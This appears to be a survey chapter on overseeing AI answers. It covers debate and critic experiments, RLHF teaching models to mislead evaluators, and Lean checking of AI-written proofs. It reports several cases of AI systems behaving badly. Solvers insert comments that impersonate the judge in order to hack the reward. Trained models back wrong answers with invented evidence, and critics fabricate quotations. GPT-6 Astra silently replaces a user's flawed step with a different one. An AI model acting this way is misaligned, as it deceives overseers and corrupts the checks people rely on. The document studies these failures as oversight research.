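Developers can train a model on tasks without known answers by using a judge's verdict on each answer as the reward. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes these verdicts, or "reward labels", more accurate. A strong model proposed a solution, another copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and answer. Nobody told the proposer to defend a false answer, so the test is closer to ordinary use than most debate experiments.

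The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. In three of five pairings of models, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points, and judges approved about 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

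Debate helped when the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did from the answer alone. In those pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic. Adding a second adviser to argue for the answer did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence also made the judge check less. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. An assistant meant to help a reviewer can therefore make her review less, although this experiment shows this only for AI reviewers.

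Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also measured the quality of the labels without training a model on them, so the results do not show whether the labels would stay accurate once a system began to exploit the judge.

### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

Debate gives each side a reason to persuade the judge, even when its answer is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two strong models to work together instead. The models look for the "crux" of their disagreement, the premise or step that it depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

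The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers initially disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which could see the questions but usually could not answer them.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| A cooperative exchange | 62.1% |

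Tossing a coin to choose between the advisers' answers would have scored 50%, so the debates did not usefully help these judges choose. Cooperation did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets. The gain depended heavily on the advisers, averaging 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 worked with Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.3 points when GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4o and Claude, two independent sets of arguments were slightly better than cooperation.

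These figures are weak evidence of how well the judge can check a claim. The advisers almost always reached agreement, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended mostly on whether they had agreed on the right answer. Someone who ignored the discussion and always believed the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, though in practice a user might not know which adviser is better.

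Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are honest. Two advisers that are dishonest or share a mistake could agree on a falsehood, and a judge that accepts nearly every consensus would not reject it. The case for cooperation is strongest when the judge is very weak. With more capable judges, debate outperformed cooperation by about 3 to 4 points.

### When answers are optimised to pass

In the experiments so far, the systems being judged might have been trying to persuade, but they had not learned from these judges' mistakes. Models can learn from such mistakes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

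In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared answers from the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evaluators had ways to check the answers but little time to do so. About 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

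Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. On questions about passages, when the reward came from general ratings of chatbots, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When the reward was designed for that task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

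We can use these figures to limit how much an approval was worth. Suppose that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that evaluators approve every right answer, which is the most favourable assumption. Before training, an approval would raise the probability that the answer is right to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.467) ≈ 68%

After training, the same calculation gives about 59%. (Wen and colleagues measured these rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the figures might differ on easier ones.)

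The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write, even when it failed on other inputs. To imitate evaluators' reliance on simple tests, Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A method that detected planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance at detecting these errors.

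The experiment used small models from several years ago, and people with more time would presumably have approved fewer wrong answers. Still, the experiment shows why a good record on ordinary answers may not last. Prover-verifier training worked better, but it relied on known answers.

A model can also promote falsehoods effectively without such training, if someone instructs it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model. The model argued either for or against the theory and had permission to lie. It could shift average belief substantially in either direction, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more.

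The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy caused more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could reverse the effect of arguments in favour of a conspiracy. Participants had no opposing adviser during the conversation, so the experiment does not show how they would have judged a debate.

#### Training with a critic

When training exploits a judge's weaknesses, a critic might be able to point this out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. "Reward hacking" means earning a reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback instead of human feedback. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its final answers were right.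 The judge saw the problem and the written solution but not the correct answer. Training updated the solver but not the judge.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. Rewards continued to rise while the solver's accuracy fell.

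In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then remained about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The small gain of 2 points matters less than avoiding the later decline, because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training.

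When the experimenters did not limit the length of the critic's comments, it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which impressed the judge, and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think some such restriction is necessary with current models, because otherwise debate training will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. They report that Wells and others (2026), in a similar experiment on easier problems, found that the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

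The experimenters told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to raise only important flaws, but it learned to look for minor faults anyway because that earned rewards. In another version, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. This critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions well. Recognising a wrong answer is evidently easier than convincing a weak judge that it is wrong.

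Kenton and colleagues also made the judge much weaker by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread problems, and the judge often accepted these arguments. Allowing the solver to reply made the verdicts more reliable. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that rebuttals did not improve reward labels.

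Some simpler remedies failed. The solver's accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly when it was asked to set out its work in numbered steps, even though these might seem easier to check. When the judge was asked to pick the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

This is good evidence that a critic can slow the exploitation of a weak AI judge in mathematics, but it does not show that the same training would protect human judges. People have different weaknesses, and a training run may need far more verdicts than they could supply.

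### What questions with known answers leave out

Experimenters can count a judge's mistakes only against an answer key that someone has produced. Several readers with no time limit produced the key for the passages that Wen and colleagues used. Their study therefore measures how far hurried people fall short of unhurried ones. This is a useful comparison between a feasible standard and a slightly idealised one, but it cannot detect errors that both groups share.

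Answer keys can also be wrong. While running debates on another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found cases where the tests did not match the written task. A judge who correctly followed the written task might disagree with the tests, and the experiment would record her verdict as a mistake.

In many experiments, judges choose between two answers, exactly one of which is right, so a judge who finds a serious flaw in one can safely choose the other. A user who asks an AI system about a medical treatment lacks this advantage, because the system's answer and a critic's alternative may both be wrong.

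Researchers use "sandwiching" to imitate people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The judge knows less than the AI system, but the experimenters know enough to check her verdict. This shows whether a method helps people judge more than they could alone. But the AI's advantage may be different in kind when no human expert can check the verdict. A judge who has not read a story can still understand any passage from it, but she may not understand the decisive step in an advanced scientific argument even when a debater shows it to her.

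The evidence that debate training works also depends on having an answer key. Kenton and colleagues knew that the solver without a critic was getting worse because they could compare its answers with the key. A developer training a system to design experiments or assess policies would have no such key and would see only rising rewards.

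## Formal checking and human reading of AI-written proofs

Mathematicians have no answer key for an unsolved problem, but they do have something close to an unlimited auditor, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof is. Experts also read proofs to look for mistakes, which is a much older way of checking them. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that passed formal checking but that experts struggled to check by reading.

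Mathematics is a good test case for this dispute because later discoveries cannot invalidate a valid proof, and a complete proof contains everything an auditor needs. A human reader therefore differs from an ideal one mainly in time, skill and accuracy. A proof-checking program still falls short of an ideal auditor because it can only check proofs it is given, so it cannot confirm a true claim submitted without one.

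### Proofs too long to read

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this result, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and having a computer check them. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Gamburd (2026) quotes Haken's remark that the computer could have printed the whole proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?"

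The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant letting a kind of experiment into mathematics, because the evidence for a crucial step was the output of a computer run.

Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon first proves results that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer had the same form, although people may have better evidence that the computer is reliable than the Martians have for Simon.

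The same problem arose with the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a few hundred pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then started the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof, which took until 2014.

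The referees checked the proof unusually thoroughly, but could still say only that it was probably correct. Flyspeck's formal proof removed most of the remaining doubt. The four-colour theorem had already received a formal proof in 2005. In both cases, though, people had devised the strategy and could explain it to each other, which Gamburd thinks matters more than how much work the computer did.

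### What Lean checks

Many recent AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing such a version was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI has made it much quicker. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that by September 2026, AI systems had formally verified two proofs that had earlier won their authors the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

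People and AI systems can use any software they like to find the steps of a Lean proof. Nobody has to trust that software, because a program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against fixed logical rules. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect closely, and programmers have written independent versions of it. It could still have a bug, but otherwise a dishonest author can't get an invalid proof accepted by being clever or persuasive. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to accept a proof on its author's authority.

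A Lean file can compile without errors and still lack a complete proof. An author can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean accepts with a warning, or add an assumption as an axiom. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that a company's profit, its revenue minus its costs, was never negative. If she represents the amounts as natural numbers, which cannot go below zero, Lean computes 3 minus 5 as 0 and will accept a proof whatever the accounts show. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the company lost money.

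Both experts and AI systems can make subtler mistakes of this kind. In January 2026, a participant in a forum for Lean users looked at a public repository that states the Millennium Prize problems in Lean (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2026). These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The participant remembered the repository as mostly AI-generated, and he thought its statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong.

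### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased systems had proved that this can happen. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write and verify a Lean version, compared with more than a decade for Flyspeck.

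The Lean version is 616,000 lines long, according to Gamburd. OpenAI also released a 166-page paper for human readers, but nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it when Gamburd wrote his essay later that month.

OpenAI's result is narrower than some reports suggested. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force sets it moving. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles it. OpenAI claims C and D, which allow such a force and say that the flow can break down. The result does not show whether the flow can break down without an external force. The Lean proof does not support Scientific American's claim that the equations are "fatally flawed". International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* made the opposite mistake, also unsupported by the Lean proof, of describing all four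 statements as required, which would make the result half a solution.

Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the Lean code had compiled as expected, so the consensus among mathematicians was that the proof is correct. But he said that the paper "doesn't teach us much". It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

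The Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted the proof as of September. According to International Business Times, mathematicians often take at least two years to scrutinise a proof of this importance. The proof had passed an almost ideal check of its logic within days, but the established check by human readers had hardly begun.

### A paper and a program with different proofs

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published online on 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean version had not verified parts of the 166 pages, although a reader might assume that it had.

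They begin with a school-level example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem says that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This factorisation fails at x = 0, where p is 1 but the right-hand side is −1. They asked the model to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw Lean accept it might have concluded that her own proof was right.

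Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the Lean proof matches the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to find a different argument to succeed.

The first mismatch they report in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result. Part of the lemma bounds the solution of a certain equation and its derivatives. To bound the first *m* derivatives, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the function that the equation starts from. The corresponding Lean results use *m* + 5, so they assume more and are weaker.

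This mismatch does not suggest that the paper is wrong. Both arguments break a function into waves and add up limits on the size of each wave. In the paper, these limits shrink with the cube of the wave's frequency, while in the Lean proof they shrink with the fourth power. In two dimensions, any power above two gives a finite total, so both methods work. But a researcher who wanted to use the four-derivative version could not cite the Lean proof for it.

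The second mismatch is larger. The paper and the Lean proof both bound an integral involving the fluid's pressure, as a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same, but they reach different bounds by different methods. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the size of the flow, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the flow varies. Neither can easily replace the other. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, and the Lean proof uses a more elementary version of it.

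Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error, but they want it to go through the same peer review as any other proof. Hansen told Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026) that he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

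That reply is plausible and consistent with OpenAI's description of the code as a formalisation of the paper's "results". But even if it is right, the main point stands, because Lean has then checked only one of two proofs, and not the one OpenAI wrote up for people.

#### Can anyone check the match?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer could do this checking in general. A translator has to resolve ambiguities in the text, and some of these depend on unsolved problems. For example, an author might write "let *n* be the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes". Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so a translator cannot tell whether *n* refers to anything. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is harder in general than the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop.

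This result concerns the hardest cases. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop, and mathematicians can still compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code. In the study itself, for example, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which passages worried them, and within about three and a half minutes it had pointed out each mismatch and the relevant lines. They then checked these by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. As in debate, a second system showed the human checkers where to look.

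Developers could make the task easier by publishing a list that pairs each lemma in a paper with the Lean statement that supports it and marks any lemma without one. Teams of mathematicians already write similar outlines for large Lean projects. Readers would still have to check that the pairs match, but they would know which lemmas had no formal support. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

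### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On the day the study appeared, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Many but not all of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

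Human reading cannot keep up with releases of this size. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, the work would take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years for one person. If every manuscript instead came with a Lean proof, and an expert needed one day to compare each formal statement with the written one, the same person would finish in a tenth of the time. She would know that the theorems were true, but not whether the written arguments were right or interesting.

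As with other track records on checkable claims, the manuscripts with Lean proofs are a poor guide to the rest. Some results may lack a formal proof only because nobody has tried to write one or because Lean's library does not yet cover the subject, but others may lack one because the argument has a gap.

OpenAI's next release, on 26 October, gave people a larger role. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts have to turn into understanding. For mathematics, OpenAI only published the output. For a computer science result, it published the output and asked a group of experts to explain it. The result contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and the group includes the researchers who proposed the hypothesis.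 For physics, OpenAI let a committee decide when to publish anything.

### Yang–Mills and the committee of five

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that someone can construct it without approximations or contradictions, and that it has a "mass gap", which implies that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had completed the first part, the proof of existence. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Peter Woit, a frequent critic of hype in physics, quotes OpenAI's timetable, in which the model had written a proof by 9 September and OpenAI had finished the Lean version on 16 October.

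The written proof is 1,147 pages long. At first, OpenAI gave it only to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, chaired by David Gross. The committee did not try to follow the whole argument, but worked on the tasks that Lean leaves to people. According to its second statement, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), it was checking that the definitions and the problem statement in the Lean code match the standard ones, and that the code agrees with the written proof.

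On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. It still withheld the manuscript, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand", as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. On 25 November, after much criticism, it released the rest of the material it held, marked as unassessed.

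According to the statement that accompanied this release, the formal theorem OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed. A program had confirmed that the original proof was valid, but a person who relied on that alone would have accepted a claim the theorem did not establish. The committee also found that the material did not properly credit earlier work, which no proof checker would detect.

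#### Is it the theorem that the problem asks for?

Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues the claim is still misleading. The official problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the author also establishes properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. Woit says OpenAI has proved only weak existence.

A simple example shows what the exclusion is for. Physicists approximate the theory on finer and finer grids and ask what the approximations approach. A standard argument, called compactness, can show that some selection of them approaches a limit, without showing what the limit is like. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, some selection of terms must approach a limit because all the terms lie between 0 and 1. But one selection approaches 0 and another approaches 1, so we learn very little about a limit from knowing only that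 it exists.

Jaffe is a member of the committee that judged the proof a success, and Witten called it a "very important milestone", so Woit's reading is not obviously right. The committee's stronger tests may also establish enough about the limit to meet the exclusion. To settle the question, an expert would have to compare what the code proves about the limit with what the problem description requires. Running the proof checker again would not help, since neither side disputes its result.

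### What it takes to accept a proof

The strongest reason to let machine checking decide is that people are bad at checking very long arguments. Suppose that a 166-page paper has 20 steps on each page and that a reader judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time. She has about a 3.6% chance of judging all 3,320 steps correctly. Lean's kernel does not have this problem. On this view, mathematicians should accept a theorem once Lean has accepted the proof and experts have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, even if they do not yet understand the proof.

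That second condition is easy to underrate. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. This is fair if the formal statement is correct, but in the first Yang–Mills theorem a company got the statement slightly wrong, despite having every reason to be careful. People can at least meet this condition, because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Five physicists needed about two weeks after the announcement to satisfy themselves about theirs.

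Others think that a proof must also be understood. Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase, where a higher step means that people have followed less of the proof. He puts the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the lower steps, because people understood why both theorems were true. He puts a result that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster obtained with AI assistance only slightly higher, because Buckmaster could explain its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a step above that, because people have not read it in full, though presumably they could. Gamburd worries most about the next step, where proofs will be too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

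He expects AI systems to reach it because training rewards a proof that the checker accepts, whether or not people can read it. The school maths experiments described earlier support this expectation, since solutions became almost unintelligible. But they also showed that developers can reward legibility, though the system then loses some accuracy.

Gamburd also claims that for three centuries mathematicians understood whatever they certified, apart from a few contested exceptions. That seems too strong. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages in hundreds of papers, and hardly anyone has read them all. Mathematicians relied on each other's reports long before they relied on Lean, but somebody used to understand each part of a proof.

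The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Gamburd does not object to using certificates. He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that knowing a route is free of obstacles is not enough for understanding a theory, and adds that a certificate shows only that the route is clear. He also quotes Peter Sarnak, who considers a future in which mathematicians know that important statements are true without understanding why. Both descriptions assume that the theorem has been established. A proof does not become invalid when it grows too long for us to survey, so surveyability is a poor test of whether a theorem is true, though a much better test of whether mathematicians have gained the understanding they wanted from the proof.

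Understanding also affects what people should accept. A mathematician who understands why a theorem holds can see which assumptions matter, notice when a formal statement looks suspiciously easy, and adapt the method to another problem. Someone with just the certificate can only use the theorem exactly as stated.

#### Proofs that nobody outside can see

Between 26 October and 10 November, people outside OpenAI and its committee could neither run the Yang–Mills proof through Lean nor read it. A proof withheld in this way meets neither standard. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that a mathematical claim is not a result until someone can check it. OpenAI released the Navier-Stokes proof later the same day. After 10 November, outsiders could check the Yang–Mills proof by machine, and within hours, according to Woit, other groups were using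 AI agents to write explanations from the code. After 25 November, people could also read OpenAI's own version.

The committee defended a short delay by saying it could then release the material with an account of what the material does and does not establish. It compared the delay to the few days that preprint servers hold submissions. A reader of Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) replied that a better comparison would be a server that published exciting titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. Woit similarly complained that the delay had left others no way to challenge OpenAI's claims. OpenAI's own mathematics advisers had called for immediate release.

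The discovery of the weak theorem shows that checking before release has some value. But the critics are right about the order of events. The delay's benefit depended on keeping a misleading account from spreading, and OpenAI had already announced the result. A company that wants a committee to check its proof first could also delay the announcement.

During the delay, the committee's verdict still gave outsiders some evidence in the form of testimony from named experts, much like a pharmacist's advice to a patient. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to take the news seriously, but not for a mathematician who plans to build on the result, because she needs the theorem itself.

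### Claims that no proof checker can test

Most of what AI systems assert cannot be written in Lean. No formal proof will show that a medicine is safe or that a new tax will reduce smoking, because such claims depend on evidence about the world. A program can still check parts of them, formally or at least mechanically. It can confirm that a dose calculation is correct or that a reported average follows from the data, which leaves people more time to judge whether the data are any good.

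The problem of the weak theorem also arises outside mathematics. An AI system might claim that a drug prevents heart attacks and support this with a flawless trial showing that it lowers cholesterol. The trial is good evidence, but for a different claim. Reviewers in any field can ask exactly what a test would establish before they check how well it was carried out. The Yang–Mills committee found a fault this way without following 1,147 pages of argument.

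The mismatch between the paper and the code has a parallel in medicine. A biopsy may confirm an AI system's diagnosis without verifying the reasons the system gave for it. If those reasons are wrong, a doctor who learns from them may misdiagnose the next patient. The explanation therefore needs to be checked separately when a check covers only the conclusion.

Lean does not provide this security in most other fields. Woit points out that if an AI-written mathematics paper comes with a Lean-checked proof of something new and important, readers know that it contains something worthwhile, so it may be worth digging through bad writing. An AI-written paper in theoretical physics gives them no such assurance, and language models are extremely good at producing work that looks valuable when it isn't. In most fields, then, a reader who cannot follow a long AI-written argument has no formal check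 to rely on, and she has much less reason to accept its conclusion than the mathematicians who could not follow the Navier–Stokes paper had.
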